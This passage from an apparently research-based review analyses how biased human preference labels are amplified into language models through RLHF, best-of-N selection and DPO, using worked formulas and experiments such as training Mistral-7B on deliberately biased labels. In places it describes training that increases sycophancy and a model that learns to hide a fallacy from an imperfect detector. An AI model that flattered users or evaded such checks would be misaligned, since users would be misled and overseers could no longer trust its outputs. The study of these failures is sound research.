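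The corrected reward models scored about the same as the originals on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The researchers present this as good news because the correction did no harm. The similar scores also suggest that a developer relying on RewardBench would not have noticed the problem.

In principle, this method should suit reasoning errors better than style, because a conjunction error is always an error. A list is sometimes the best format, so teaching a reward model to mark lists down will produce some new mistakes. However, Bharadwaj and colleagues did not try the method on reasoning or use the corrected reward models to train a language model.

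### The conditions under which people label

The same person may label differently depending on the instructions, what they believe about the system, and perhaps how they feel at the time.

Hosking and colleagues found, almost by accident, that instructions affect ratings. Crowdworkers who had gone through the list of possible faults gave overall scores that followed those faults more closely than the scores of people who had never seen the list. A developer could use this effect by asking raters to check an answer's probabilities before they choose. The effect also means that a measured rate of bias in labels depends on the instructions as well as on the raters.

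D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF should be understood partly as survey research, because developers choose respondents, tell them in advance how to interpret "good" behaviour, and filter or merge their disagreements. After reading OpenAI's public technical reports and product documents from 2017 onwards, they conclude that the practice falls short of survey standards, including in construct validity (whether a question measures what it is meant to measure) and in defining the population that the raters represent. They examined documents rather than labels, so they give no error rate. But a preference for a friendly wrong answer could come from the instruction sheet, even if the raters reasoned well.

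Survey researchers have also long known that people will answer questions on which they have no settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies this to labelling and warns that reward models may learn the effects of framing, differing interpretations and random responses. It accepts that raters probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than the other. But stable preferences can still reflect a shared fallacy. Someone who judges "feminist bank teller" more probable than "bank teller" today will probably do the same next week, and so would pass a check for consistent answers.

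Raters' beliefs about the system can also matter. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to help improve a simulated self-driving car by comparing pairs of videos. Each pair showed two legal drives, a faster one that left little room for error and a slower, safer one. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing.

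People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crash was the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the other person was. Neither group differed detectably from the people who had watched nothing. The analysis included only 46 people per group, out of 259 recruits in total, and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence.

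Someone who expects the car to make mistakes has good reason to want it to keep its distance from pedestrians, so calling this a bias needs qualification. The label becomes a problem when the belief behind it is false, as Dandekar and colleagues show in a simulation of an agent crossing a grid with cliffs. When the agent moved without error, its average reward was 7.92 after training on labels from a simulated rater who assumed flawless movement, and 3.47 after training on labels from a rater who expected half its moves to be random. When half the agent's moves really were random, the pessimistic rater's labels led to the higher average reward (−7.36 against −8.45).

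The driving study didn't involve text. A rater who believes a chatbot is good at arithmetic might check its sums less carefully, but the study can't show whether this happens.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress could have a similar influence, leading raters who work under sustained strain, or who read a lot of distressing material, to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. In their example with invented numbers, 20% of labels come from raters under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the supportive answer by 15 percentage points. The overall rate then rises by 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 points. If it rises from 50% to 53%, a reward model that fits the labels exactly will raise the supportive answer's score, relative to the other answer's, by 0.12 in log-odds.

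Raters who share a vendor, a schedule and a stream of upsetting prompts are likely to make similar errors, which makes the shift harder to measure. If raters work in clusters of n and judgments within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation does not make the average shift larger.

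Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit and do not claim to have found the effect in any deployed model. Their evidence that annotation work is stressful comes mostly from content moderators, who review violent and abusive material, and they acknowledge that little is known about people who rank chatbot answers. Their most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for unconditionally supportive answers will grow with exposure to distressing content. Only a company with records of individual raters could test this. Outsiders could test whether a model's emotional tone is strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral ones, but a positive result would be hard to interpret because the company might have designed the model to respond that way.

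### Little evidence on errors of reasoning

Very little of this evidence concerns questions with a normative answer. The five features in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* are matters of style, though agreement with the user is a partial exception. In the driving study, neither video in a pair was the wrong choice. There was a right answer when crowdworkers missed factual errors, but overlooking a false statement is different from reading two arguments and preferring the fallacious one.

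None of these studies measured the label bias rate for the conjunction fallacy, base-rate neglect or any other bias on the standard lists. For the conjunction fallacy, the nearest figure is the 65% of Tversky and Kahneman's students who preferred the argument from resemblance. Those students were not raters, and they read two short arguments rather than two full chatbot answers. Horter and colleagues avoided the need for a measured rate by constructing biased labels themselves.

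Outside researchers have limited data to study. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no openly released model comes with fully open human preference data. Even a large dataset may contain few pairs in which one answer commits a fallacy and the other avoids it. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, offer a method that could help check whether a dataset has such pairs. They use sparse autoencoders, networks that break text down into features a person can interpret, to describe which preferences a dataset can measure, without having to list the features in advance.

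If such pairs are rare, a reward model learns almost nothing directly about the fallacy, and its scores will depend on other differences between the two answers, including stylistic ones such as length. A correct answer to a base-rate problem usually needs several lines of working, so a reward model that favours longer answers might prefer it for its length rather than its correctness. In the Linda problem, the same preference would favour the fallacious answer, which can draw on every detail of her biography, while the correct one needs only a sentence.

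## How can a modest tilt in the labels become a large one in the model?

A reward model can reproduce its raters' preferences perfectly and still lead to a language model far more biased than the raters. The distortion Xiao and colleagues describe arises in the optimisation step, and they stress that it does not depend on a faulty reward model. A case with only two possible answers shows how it arises.

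### Two answers to one question

Suppose a question has one biased and one normative answer, and the model always gives one of them. Raters prefer the biased answer in a fraction q of comparisons. The starting model gives the biased answer with probability p₀, and we want to find the probability p that the trained model gives it.

The reward model comes first. Most reward models convert differences in score into preferences with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If the biased answer scores b and the normative answer scores n, then

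q = exp(b) / (exp(b) + exp(n))

where exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Dividing q by 1 − q and taking the natural logarithm (ln) gives

b − n = ln(q / (1 − q))

The left-hand side is the reward gap. It equals the log-odds of the raters' preference, so it is 0.405 if 60% of raters prefer the biased answer, zero if they split evenly, and −0.201 if 45% prefer it. Xiao and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough reward model, the training error is smallest when the scores imply exactly the raters' proportions, so in principle training finds this gap.

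Next comes optimisation, with its penalty on drift from the starting model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two answers is

KL = p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))

This is zero when p equals p₀ and grows as they move apart. Training looks for the p that maximises

p × b + (1 − p) × n − (1/β) × KL

The first two terms are the average reward. The optimisation strength β sets the price of drift: a large β makes drift cheap. (Xiao and colleagues, like many others, write β for the price itself, so their 0.1 is a strength of 10 here.)

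Now suppose b is larger than n, and raise p a little. The average reward increases at a constant rate, b − n. The penalty costs nothing at first, but each further step away from p₀ costs more than the last. Raising p stops being worthwhile when the extra reward equals the extra cost, which happens at

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + β × (b − n)

Training therefore adds β times the reward gap to the log-odds of the biased answer. In terms of ordinary odds, after substituting the value of the gap, this becomes

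p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × (q/(1 − q))^β

The exponent β makes a modest tilt large. Raters who prefer the biased answer 60% of the time have odds of 1.5 in its favour. Training multiplies the model's odds by 1.5 at β = 1, by 1.5² at β = 2, and so on. If the starting model gives the biased answer 20% of the time, its odds are 0.25, and the results are as follows.

| Optimisation strength (β) | Multiplier on the odds | Odds after training | Rate of biased answers |
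|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 1 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 27.3% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.56 | 36% |
| 4.42 | 6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 5 | 7.59 | 1.90 | 65.5% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 14.4 | 93.5% |

Overshoot begins just above β = 4.4, where the model passes the raters' 60%. Below that, training makes the model more biased than it was but less biased than its labels. In general, when q is above 50%, overshoot requires

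β > 1 − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) / ln(q/(1 − q))

If raters favor an answer 60% of the time, a model that starts at 50% ends up above 60% at any β above 1, while a model that starts at 1% does so only when β is above 12.3. Xiao and colleagues point out that a model matches its raters when β is 1 and the starting model is evenly split. Any other match holds only for a particular value of q.

A β of 10 is not unusual, since Xiao and colleagues ran their own experiments at strengths of 1, 2 and 10. But a developer's β alone is not enough to find the result in the table, because the result depends only on the product of β and the reward gap. Doubling every reward score has the same effect as doubling β, and developers often rescale rewards for practical reasons. The table holds only if the scores are still in the units that the Bradley–Terry formula gives them.

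### The 50% line

If raters prefer the biased answer 45% of the time, the reward gap is negative, and the same exponent lowers the model's rate of biased answers. At β = 5, a model that starts at 50% falls to 27%, well below the raters' own rate, so training improves the model even though almost half the labels are wrong. If raters prefer the biased answer exactly 50% of the time, the multiplier is 1 and training does not change the model's rate at any β.

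So as training gets stronger, it matters less how many raters prefer the biased answer and more whether they are a majority. That convergence can be slow. Xiao and colleagues' example, in which a 51% majority takes over completely, assumes no penalty on drift. With a penalty, raising the rate of biased answers from 20% to 90% with a 51% majority would take a β of about 90.

An average q across many questions can be misleading, because the model can become more biased overall even when that average is below 50%. Suppose raters prefer the biased answer 70% of the time on 40 questions and 30% of the time on another 60, for an average of 46%. If the starting model gives the biased answer to every question 20% of the time, then at β = 5 its rate rises to 94.5% on the 40 questions and falls to 0.4% on the 60. The overall rate almost doubles, from 20% to 38%. If q had been 46% on every question,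 the overall rate would have halved to 10%.

This calculation assumes that the reward model learns a separate gap for each question. A reward model that couldn't distinguish the two groups would learn a single gap close to the average, and training would reduce the bias on all 100 questions, so a cruder reward model would be safer in this case. Relying on this would be unwise, because real reward models fall between the two extremes and nobody knows in advance which questions they will treat as alike.

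The exponent also magnifies chance error in the labels. If raters are evenly split on a question and 20 of them label it, at least 12 will prefer the biased answer about a quarter of the time. A reward model that fitted a 12–8 split exactly would have the same gap as in the table, and at β = 5 it would raise the language model's rate of biased answers from 20% to 65.5%. Pooling labels over many similar questions removes most of this error.

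### More than two answers

Real models can express the same fallacy in many ways, some of which earn higher rewards than others, but the solution has the same form. Training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(β × its reward), then rescales the results to add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this and describes it as an exponential tilt of the starting model.

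Shapira and colleagues use this solution to find out when a behaviour becomes more common. They are interested in sycophancy, but their theorem covers any behaviour that one can mark as present or absent in an answer, including the conjunction fallacy. Call exp(β × reward) the *weight* of an answer. Then

change in the rate = covariance of "is biased" and weight / average weight

with the covariance and the average both taken over the starting model's answers. Covariance measures whether two quantities rise together. The rate of biased answers therefore goes up exactly when biased answers tend to have more weight than the rest. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the right-hand side becomes

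p₀(1 − p₀) × (average weight of biased answers − average weight of normative answers) / average weight

The two-answer case provides a check. Only differences in reward matter, so the normative answer can have a score of zero, which gives it a weight of 1. At β = 5, the biased answer has a weight of 7.59. The average weight is 0.2 × 7.59 + 0.8 × 1, or 2.32. The change is 0.16 × 6.59 / 2.32, or 45.5 percentage points, which raises the biased answer's probability from 20% to 65.5%, as before.

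Average weights are hard to estimate because a few high-scoring answers can dominate them. When β is small, we can compare average rewards instead. If biased answers have a higher average reward than normative ones, the rate of biased answers rises by roughly β × p₀(1 − p₀) × the difference in average reward. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the *mean reward gap*.

They then trace the gap back to the raters. Only comparisons between a biased answer and a normative one show which kind the raters favour. For each of these mixed pairs, they convert the share of raters who prefer the biased answer to log-odds. The average over all mixed pairs is the *mixed-pair bias statistic*. If the raters' preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model has learned them fully, the statistic equals the mean reward gap. With only two answers, it reduces to ln(q/(1 − q)).

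This gives "biased labels" a precise meaning that someone could measure before training. It also shows that the problem isn't specific to one algorithm. If the statistic is positive for a question, under these assumptions at least some amount of training will make the model's answers to it more biased.

### Where the argument breaks down

Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited labels and an optimiser that finds the exact solution. They acknowledge that neither assumption holds for deployed systems. They also construct examples in which the simpler tests give the wrong answer.

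If the starting model almost always gives the same answer, the small factor p₀(1 − p₀) protects it from the raters' bias, but only when training is moderate. With raters who favor an answer 60% of the time, a model that starts out giving that answer 1% of the time gives it 7% of the time at β = 5 but 37% at β = 10. Only a starting rate of exactly zero gives complete protection, because no multiplier can raise it.

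**Rare but intense rejections.** The mixed-pair statistic averages log-odds rather than percentages, so near-unanimous verdicts weigh heavily in it. Suppose nine in ten biased answers each beat a normative answer 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad (say, rude as well as fallacious) that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer the biased answer in 54% of mixed comparisons. But the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595, or −0.095, so the mean reward gap favours the normative answers.

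A negative mean reward gap is weak reassurance about a model that has had a realistic amount of training. In the same example, the rate of biased answers falls only when β is below about 0.1. A larger β nearly eliminates the rude answers, and the remaining biased answers become more common because they earn higher reward than the unbiased ones. A model that starts with 20% biased answers reaches 63% at β = 5, compared with 65.5% if there had been no rude answers.

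Strong optimisation favours the kind of answer with the highest-scoring examples, even if that kind scores worse on average. Suppose every normative answer scores 1, while nine in ten biased answers score 0 and the tenth scores 3, for an average of 0.3. If 20% of answers are biased at the start, weak training (β = 0.5) reduces that share to 17%, but stronger training (β = 2) raises it to 58%. The high-scoring biased answers might be fallacious ones that are also long and confident. In Shapira and colleagues' counterexample, the roles are reversed, and a few very high-scoring normative answers eventually reverse a rise in bias as optimisation gets stronger. In both cases, bias can fall at one optimisation strength and rise at another.

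**Preferences that no single score can express.** The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single score, so if raters prefer one answer to a second and the second to a third, they must prefer the first to the third even more strongly. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four answers in which some preferences form a cycle instead. Raters prefer answer B to D 98% of the time, D to C 94%, and C to B 64%. The mixed-pair statistic is +0.316, so the labels lean towards agreeing with the user, but the best-fitting reward model leans the other way, with a mean reward gap of −0.066.

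They also prove a limit on how much a poor fit can shrink the reward gap. If every actual and fitted preference on mixed pairs lies between 10% and 90%, the mean gap is at least the statistic minus *e*/0.09, where *e* is the average fitting error. For a statistic of 0.405, the gap is at least 0.18 when the average error is 2 percentage points. At 4 points the bound is negative, so a positive gap is no longer guaranteed.

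**Early stopping.** Developers often stop training before it reaches the optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the tilted model, so every improvement in the objective brings the model closer to that target. In the two-answer case, the rate rises from 20% towards 65.5%, and stopping early leaves it somewhere in between. This can prevent overshoot, but the rate still rises, and as Xiao and colleagues note, early stopping doesn't correct the target. Developers also can't tell from the reward when to stop, because it keeps rising all the way to the optimum.

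### A penalty that blocks the increase

If a developer can recognise biased answers automatically, there is a direct remedy. Shapira and colleagues look for a model that gives the biased answer no more often than the starting model did, and that otherwise stays as close as possible to the model that ordinary training would have produced. They prove that exactly one model fits this description. Training reaches it by subtracting a fixed amount λ from the reward of every biased answer, where

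λ = (1/β) × ln(average weight of biased answers / average weight of normative answers)

If this value is negative, λ is zero, because training would have reduced the bias without a penalty. The paper calls λ an agreement penalty because, in the case it covers, the biased answer agrees with the user's mistake.

In the two-answer example, λ is 0.405 at every β, which cancels the reward gap and keeps the rate at 20%. With many answers, the penalty has the advantage of lowering the reward of every biased answer by the same amount, so it preserves the reward model's preferences among biased answers and among normative ones. For example, if raters also taught the model to write clearly, it will still do so.

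The penalty does not remove the starting model's bias. A model that committed the conjunction fallacy 20% of the time before preference training will still commit it 20% of the time afterwards. Shapira and colleagues chose this target because they want to neutralise the effect of training. A developer who wanted fewer errors could use a larger penalty.

Computing a separate λ for each prompt would also take a lot of computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore offer a version with one λ for all prompts, which holds the average rate steady but allows it to rise on some prompts and fall on others. The detector is a harder problem, because training against an imperfect one rewards the biased answers it misses. A model might therefore learn to commit the fallacy in less obvious words. With the decoy effect, a single answer contains no error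 to detect.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty. They cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy, but that work used the reward to select among finished answers rather than to train a model.

### Picking the best of several answers

A developer can also use a reward model without changing the language model. In *best-of-N* selection, the language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

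The worst case is easy to calculate. Suppose every biased answer scores higher than every normative one. The winner is then biased unless all N answers are normative, which has a probability of (1 − p₀)^N. The rate of biased answers is therefore

1 − (1 − p₀)^N

From a starting rate of 20%, this gives 36% at N = 2, 59% at N = 4, 83% at N = 8 and 97% at N = 16. A developer would need a β of about 12 to reach 97% through training with 60% raters.

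Best-of-16 depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers, not on the size of the gaps between their scores. If the reward model put every biased answer above every normative one, raters who split 51 to 49 could cause the same 97% rate as raters who were nearly unanimous. That is unlikely when the average gap is small, because scores also vary for other reasons and the two kinds of answer usually overlap. For example, if the scores of each kind follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the averages differ by 0.405, best-of-16 raises the rate of biased answers from 20% to only about 33%.

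Shapira and colleagues' theorem for best-of-N covers both situations. Let U be an answer's rank among the starting model's answers, from 0 for the lowest reward to 1 for the highest. Then

change in the rate = N × covariance of "is biased" and U^(N − 1)

At N = 16, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely as before, and an answer in the middle becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The outcome therefore depends on which kind of answer dominates the top few per cent. This result describes the actual procedure exactly, provided there are no ties, whereas the result for training assumes a perfect optimiser. By the same theorem, selection favours accuracy when the best-scoring answers are normative. If every normative answer outscored every biased one, the 20% rate of biased answers would fall to 4% at N = 2.

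A developer who monitors drift can also underestimate the effect of best-of-N. The usual estimate of its KL divergence from the starting model is ln(N) − (N − 1)/N, or 1.84 at N = 16. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is an upper bound and that the true divergence can be smaller. In the worst case above, the true divergence is 1.44, although the rate has risen from 20% to 97%. The paper also shows that the selected answer beats a fresh answer from the starting model at most N/(N + 1) of the time, which is 94% at N = 16.

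According to *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024), best-of-N is essentially the best possible trade-off between winning such comparisons and drifting from the starting model. This is a good reason to use it when the reward model is right, but when the reward model favours a fallacy, best-of-N makes that fallacy more common with equally little drift.

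### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case in which training almost eliminates a minority preference. The two-answer formula shows that they apply the term to two different problems, only one of which is amplification.

Strong optimisation causes the first. They report that at a β of 10, when the reward model's preference for an answer exceeds 70%, the language model gives that answer more than 99% of the time. If the starting model is evenly split, the exponent in the formula produces the same result at a preference of about 61%.

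The second comes from a lopsided starting model. Suppose a model gives one answer 99% of the time before preference training, and 70% of raters prefer the alternative. At β = 1, the trained model still gives the original answer 97.7% of the time, so training has failed to correct a bias that was already there.

Their evidence of collapse in practice concerns the lopsided kind. They drew pairs of answers from two of Meta's older open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and compared the probabilities of the answers in each pair. The starting model's preference was usually close to 0% or 100%, while the reward model's was more evenly spread. They suspect length is the cause, because a text's probability shrinks with each added word.

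This is limited evidence about judgment errors, because the bias depends on the total probability of each kind of answer, which Xiao and colleagues did not measure. A model can assign one exact wording thousands of times the probability of another and still give biased answers, across all their wordings, 20% of the time.

They blame the drift penalty, because it ties the trained model to an uncorrected starting model. They show that replacing KL divergence with other standard measures of drift doesn't help. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that maximising average reward drives a model towards a single outcome, and that the penalty only opposes this and needs careful tuning.

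Each is right about one term of the formula. The starting log-odds keep a model from matching its raters, and β times the gap moves it past them. When the raters introduce a bias, the second term amplifies it and the penalty limits that amplification. Without the penalty, the model in the table would go from 20% to 100%. When the bias came from pretraining and the raters reject it, a strong penalty makes it harder to remove.

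Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for variety, which makes the trained model reproduce the reward model's proportions. OPT-1.3B produced near-gibberish when trained with the simplest version, so they applied the bonus only to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model. The restricted version reduced the mismatch between the language model and the reward model by 29% to 41% compared with standard training.

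Matching the model's answers to the raters' preference rates is proposed only for prompts without a single correct answer. On the Linda problem, which has one, suppose raters prefer the wrong answer 60% of the time. Standard training at β = 10 then produces a 93.5% error rate. Matching would lower it to 60%, which is still three times the rate before training.

### Does DPO reach the same optimum?

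Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model, but its inventors derived it from the same solution. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the steps. Since training multiplies an answer's probability by exp(β × reward), one can work backwards and treat the change in probability as an implicit reward. In the two-answer case, the implicit reward gap is

d = (1/β) × [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀))]

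DPO adjusts the model until d fits the raters' choices as closely as possible. With plenty of labels on the same pair, the best value is d = ln(q/(1 − q)), for the same reason as with the reward model. Solving for p gives the same formula as before, with the same 65.5% at β = 5 and the same overshoot above β = 4.4. In this idealised case, DPO amplifies the tilt as much as training with a reward model does.

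*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that the RLHF optimum is not always the DPO optimum, and constructs a model that scores better on DPO's objective than the RLHF optimum does.

DPO's objective depends only on how the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers change relative to each other, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. This can't happen when only two answers are possible, but a real model can give many others, and the objective does not determine which of them become more likely. A test that counted only the recorded biased answer might therefore show a fall while new wordings of the same fallacy became more common.

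Another difference arises when each pair has a single label, as is common. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 Linda-like questions, and raters preferred the biased answer on 600 of them. The label bias rate is 60% overall, but each question has only one label, so its q is either 0% or 100% and the log-odds are infinite. Whatever the value of β, a model flexible enough to fit every pair separately could always improve its DPO objective by strengthening its preference for the biased answer on those 600 questions.

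A reward model can memorise individual labels too, and Xiao and colleagues say that overfitting is typical. But its developer can test it on new comparisons and stop training before the scores become extreme. The penalty then limits how far a finite reward gap can move the language model. DPO combines the two steps, so overfitting the labels moves the language model directly. How either model would answer a new question depends on whether it learned something common to the 600 pairs, such as a preference for arguments from resemblance, or just memorised each pair, and the formula doesn't determine which happens.

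## What happens when a model is trained on deliberately biased labels?

The theory predicts that a model will become more biased if most of its training labels are biased. Horter and colleagues tested this by deliberately biasing the labels, then tried to prevent the increase in bias.

### Making the biased labels

The questions came from two collections. The smaller, the BRU dataset from *Balancing Rigor and Utility* (2024), has 205 multiple-choice questions on eight biases, including anchoring, base-rate neglect, the conjunction fallacy and the gambler's fallacy. Its creators worked with a psychologist and a medical data expert, and every question has a correct answer. The larger, CogBias, comes from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* by Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, and has 1,000 test cases for each of 30 biases that can affect managers' decisions. Malberg's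 team asks others not to train models on it, but gave Horter and colleagues permission. Horter's team left out stereotyping, which is a social bias, and kept the other 29,000 cases.

They reduced each question to two options, one normative and one biased. The BRU dataset already identified the correct answers, so a language model only had to pick the option that best matched the target bias. For CogBias, they used Malberg and colleagues' own measure to find the least and most biased options.

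The raters were simulated. Each training question appeared in four comparisons. The biased answer was labeled as preferred in three of them and the normative answer in one, so the label bias rate was 75% on every question.

### From 42% normative answers to 2%

The reward model and the language model both started as Mistral-7B, a small open base model with no supervised fine-tuning. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) trained the language model by having it write four answers to each prompt and reinforcing those that scored above the group's average. Each prompt ended with an instruction to choose A or B, and answers could be at most 15 tokens long, which left almost no room for reasoning.

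The table shows the results on 2,900 CogBias test questions, with ten sampled answers to each.

| Biased to normative labels | Label bias rate | Normative answers |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 42.4% |
| 1:1 | 50% | 47.9% |
| 3:1 | 75% | 1.8% |
| 5:1 | 83% | 1.8% |

On the BRU dataset, training on 3:1 labels reduced the share of normative answers from about 41% to about 10%.

For this model and these labels, the results support all four claims about amplification. Preference training was the only tuning the model received, so the rise in bias must have occurred during it (claims 1 and 2). The difference between the 3:1 and 1:1 runs supports claim 3. After training on labels that were 75% biased, the model gave biased answers about 98% of the time, which supports claim 4. The 98% includes replies that chose neither option, but these made up only 1% to 3% of replies in the trained BRU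 models for which Horter and colleagues give a breakdown.

Sampling temperature can explain only a little of the overshoot. Training used a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely answers even more likely. If testing used the same temperature, the model's underlying probability of a biased answer would be about 94%, still far above 75%.

### Does the direction turn at 50%?

The share of normative answers rose by 5.5 points when the labels were evenly split, although it should have stayed the same according to the two-answer formula. One possible reason is that training also rewarded any readable choice of A or B and penalized anything else. Horter and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the normative option, so a base model that sometimes failed to choose would have scored lower. Learning to pick a letter every time would move its score towards the 50% expected from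 random guessing, even if it learned nothing about the questions.

At a 3:1 ratio of biased to normative labels, the formula predicts that the model would give practically no normative answers. The 75% majority produces a reward gap of 1.10, and the drift penalty of 0.04 corresponds to an optimisation strength of 25. Multiplied together, these would add about 27 to the log-odds of the biased answer.

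GRPO probably makes the size of the majority matter even less than the formula suggests. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score, then divides by the spread of scores in the group. If two of four answers are biased, the biased ones end up with about +1 and the normative ones with about −1, whether the reward gap is 1.10 or 0.01. A 55% majority might therefore bias the model as much as a 75% one, provided the reward model learned which answer the majority preferred.

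The experiment can't confirm this because it tested no ratio between 1:1 and 3:1 and had no run in which most labels were normative. The results are consistent with a turning point at 50%, but also with one at 60% or 70%. The 5:1 run adds little because only 1.8% of answers were still normative at 3:1, which left almost no room for a further drop.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested the boundary more closely in a different kind of training. They used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to write Python programs. A checker marked each program right or wrong, and they corrupted its verdicts at random. In their theory, the outcome depends on the sign of

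J = share of correct answers accepted − share of incorrect answers accepted

For example, J is 0.5 for a checker that accepts 80% of correct programs and 30% of incorrect ones. The model improved when J was above zero and got worse when J was below zero, including on programming tasks outside the training set.

To apply their result to preference labels, we can treat a win in a comparison as acceptance. Raters who prefer the biased answer with probability q then accept the normative answer with probability 1 − q, so J = 1 − 2q. J is zero at q = 50% and −0.5 for the 3:1 labels.

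### Giving less weight to suspect labels

Horter and colleagues' remedy is also a further test of what caused the collapse. They kept the 3:1 labels, but had another language model, the judge, estimate the probability D that the preferred answer in each comparison reflected a bias. They then calculated a weight,

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

and multiplied the difference between the two answers' rewards by w when fitting the reward model. (They call this weight β and interpret it as the rater's rationality.) For CogBias, they set θ to 0.40 and k to 30, which makes the weight almost a switch: it is 0.998 when D is 0.2, 0.5 when D is 0.4 and 0.002 when D is 0.6. If the judge recognises the bias at a D of 0.6, the three biased labels on a question have a combined weight of less than 0.01. The normative label, at a D of 0.2, keeps a weight of nearly 1.

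The model trained with these weights gave the normative answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% when all labels had equal weight. The questions, answers and recorded preferences were identical, so the difference must come from the weights.

Weighting the comparisons helped only when the weights depended on the chosen answer. Giving every comparison the same reduced weight left the model at about 2%, because this rescales the rewards without changing which answer gets the higher reward. Random weights were no better. On the BRU dataset, the model gave 9.9% normative answers without weighting and 9.4% when the weights depended only on whether the question invited a bias. This rose to 54.6% when the weights depended on whether the chosen answer looked biased.

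The gain depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. The judge for CogBias, another small model called Mistral-7B-Instruct, identified the more biased answer 82.2% of the time. On the 21 biases where it was right more than 85% of the time, the weighting raised the share of normative answers by more than 80 points. On the four where it was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The 67.6% average therefore combines near-complete success on most biases with almost no improvement on a few.

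A rough calculation suggests that the judge has to be right more often than the raters are wrong. Suppose that weights are all or nothing and that the reward model treats every question about one bias alike. If the judge is right on a share *a* of the questions, the normative labels have an average weight of *a* per question and the biased labels have 3(1 − *a*). The normative labels therefore outweigh the biased ones only if *a* is above 75%. For any label bias rate q, *a* must exceed q.

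This fits the results. The judge was less than 80% accurate on every bias that showed almost no gain. The share of normative answers after weighting also fell as the labels got worse, from 82.7% at 1:1 to 67.6% at 3:1 and 53.5% at 5:1.

Horter and colleagues are more optimistic about weak judges. They added noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell to 57%, and found that its correct adjustments were still larger on average than its incorrect ones. But they calculated this from the weights without training new models, and comparing average sizes doesn't account for the three-to-one majority that the adjustments have to overcome. They also used known answers to correct the judge, testing it on 20 questions for each bias and reversing its scores for any bias it systematically got backwards.

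The remedy looks weaker on the BRU dataset. The judge there, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, was 98% accurate, but the model trained with its weights gave the normative answer only 49.2% of the time, no better than a coin toss. The roughly 164 training questions may have been too few. The test set had only 21 questions, so a different answer to one of them would move the result by almost five points.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) derives weights without a judge, by measuring how a trained reward model responds when individual comparisons count for more or less. The method targets biases such as the preference for longer answers, which win 56% to 63% of comparisons in open datasets.

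### What did the model learn?

A model that picks the biased option 98% of the time may have learned a separate shortcut for each bias without becoming a worse reasoner, because the test questions came from the same templates as the training questions. CogBias has one pair of templates for each bias, which a language model filled in with details from 200 management scenarios. In the anchoring pair, one version asks a manager what percentage of a resource to allocate to some purpose, and the other first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than, say, 87%. The model could have learned to choose the option closer to the number in the question.

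This kind of anchoring question has no correct answer, so Malberg and colleagues measure the bias by comparing a model's answers to the two versions. Horter and colleagues instead counted how often the model chose the option they had designated as normative. If their model would also choose high percentages without the anchor, it has not become more susceptible to anchoring. The BRU questions do have correct answers, and the collapse there went in the same direction, which is some evidence even with 21 test questions.

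The design also can't separate the effect of human biases from that of other errors. Because every question has two options and the same ratio of labels, a shared fallacy produces the same pattern of labels as a rater who is wrong three times in four for any other reason. The share of normative answers would probably have collapsed even if the biased options had been arbitrary wrong answers.

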